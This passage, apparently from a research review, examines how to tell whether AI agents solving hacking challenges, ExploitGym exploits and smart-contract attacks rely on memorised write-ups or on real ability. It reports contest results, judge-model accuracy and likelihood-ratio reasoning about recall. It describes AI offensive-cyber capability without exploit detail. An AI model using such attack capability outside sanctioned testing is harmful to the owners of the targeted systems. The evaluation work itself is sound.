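Agents captured 206 of the 575 flags (36%) by a route other than the supplied vulnerability. Wang and colleagues read through traces and found that the agent usually noticed a more useful flaw near the supplied one and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the supplied vulnerability was unusable and looked for a completely different one, sometimes by reading the source code and in a few cases by fuzzing. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash.

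To check how well the judge told the paths apart, two of the researchers labelled a sample of traces themselves and excluded one that was unclear, leaving 58. The GPT-5.5 judge matched their labels on all 58, and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge matched on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge classified an attack on an unrelated bug as an attack on the supplied vulnerability. Claude was the only judge for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so their numbers in the last column may be slightly low.

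The 206 flags may include documented routes, however, because the judge compared each attack with the supplied vulnerability but did not search for earlier reports of whatever flaw the agent had used instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents may already know about flaws in older software. The judge also had instructions to treat reproducing a known public exploit as a shortcut, so some of the 206 could be cases of recall.

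Wang and colleagues conclude that agents can find and exploit flaws without prior knowledge of them. The runs with fuzzing support this best, if the trace shows the crash before the agent starts building an attack on it. For each of the other runs, an evaluator could identify the flaw and check whether a bug report or fix was public before the model's training cutoff.

### Successes before any write-up existed

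New challenges remove the need to search for old write-ups. Hugglestone and colleagues entered their agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a four-hour contest at Florida State University on 15 November 2025. More than 30 teams registered, and 22 solved at least one challenge. The agent won with 215 points, ahead of human teams with 205 and 200, and every other team scored below 135. The organisers wrote the challenges for the event and had not published them, so the agent could not have recalled their solutions.

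Hugglestone and colleagues present the win as a sign of what is feasible, since it was a single event with a small margin. Results can vary a lot between contests, and the agents Lee and colleagues entered in five others solved only 6.3% of the problems. The winning agent also had more than 4,000 lines of documentation, including templates for common types of attack. It therefore showed that it could apply known techniques to new targets, as a human player does with training and notes.

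Some tests of real software use dates in a similar way. ClusterFuzz, an automated bug-finding system, reported one of the V8 bugs in ExploitGym in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training cutoff. The model was given an input that crashed only a debugging version of V8, and it turned this into a complete attack on the normal version with several standard defenses switched off. It had been told about the bug, so it only had to work out the attack. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 attacks on smart contracts, programs that manage money on a blockchain. All 12 were reported after the models' cutoffs, and the models had to find each weakness as well as exploit it. Mythos Preview succeeded on all of them in simulation.

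These results make it more plausible that an agent could solve an old challenge without remembering it. Suppose an agent solves 60% of new challenges, and would solve 95% of similar old ones if it remembered the write-ups. Success on an old challenge then favors recall by a likelihood ratio of 95/60, or about 1.6. An evaluator who started at even odds would raise the probability of recall to 61%. If the agent solved only 5% of new challenges, the ratio would be 19 and the probability 95%.

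General ability can therefore remove most of the suspicion, but it cannot turn a success into evidence against recall. Even an agent that solved 95% of new challenges would have a ratio of 1, which leaves the evaluator's odds of recall unchanged. An able agent may also remember more write-ups than a weaker one, in which case the evaluator should start with higher odds of recall.

Hugglestone and colleagues also tested their agent on 15 existing challenges, and it succeeded in 35 of 45 runs even with minimal documentation. They warn that eight of the challenges, which came from picoCTF or public tutorials, may overlap with the model's training data. The contest win is a reason to think the agent could have solved these eight without memorized solutions, but it can't show that it did.

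The desktop program that ran the agent, both in those 180 runs and during the contest, does not store logs of individual tool calls. Without these logs, nobody can measure a baseline by comparing the agent's routes with the human teams' write-ups.

### Recalling part of a route

An agent may remember the first half of a write-up and improvise the rest. Suppose it goes straight to an obscure upload page that every write-up mentions, then exploits a flaw there that none of them describes. The route as a whole is new, but the agent may have avoided most of the work by remembering where to look.

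In ExploitGym, agents often found a second flaw while studying the one they had been given. A remembered write-up could likewise lead an agent to a badly written part of the program, and so to other flaws there. An undocumented weakness right next to a documented one is therefore weaker evidence against recall than one in a part of the target that no write-up mentions.

The evaluator can judge the steps before the agent leaves the documented route separately from the steps after. For the earlier steps, the evaluator can check whether the target gave the agent a reason to take them. If the agent found the upload page by listing the site's pages, the run can be explained without memorization. If it opened the page in its first request, it may have memorized the start of the route, even though the exploit at the end is new.

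Partial recall can also make a route look new. An agent might remember the right weakness but forget the published exploit, or confuse the machine with a similar one and try an attack that happens to work. These cases are probably less common than following a remembered solution, but they are another reason to doubt that agents relying on recall depart from the write-up in only 2% of their successes.

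### When the documented route is the easiest

An agent that always follows the documented route has not done anything wrong. On the invented machine, an agent that had never seen the write-up still used the documented route in 80% of its successes, because it was easier. If an evaluator gave credit only for undocumented routes, as a strict adaptation of TED would, that agent would get no credit for those successes. The rule would also favor agents that choose needlessly difficult attacks.

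To test whether an agent can find another way in, an evaluator can ask for a second route after the first one succeeds. The agent should start again on a fresh copy of the machine so that it can't use access it has already gained. If the search finds no published account of the second route and the route works when replayed, that is good evidence that the agent can work out an attack on that machine, though it may still have recalled the first route.
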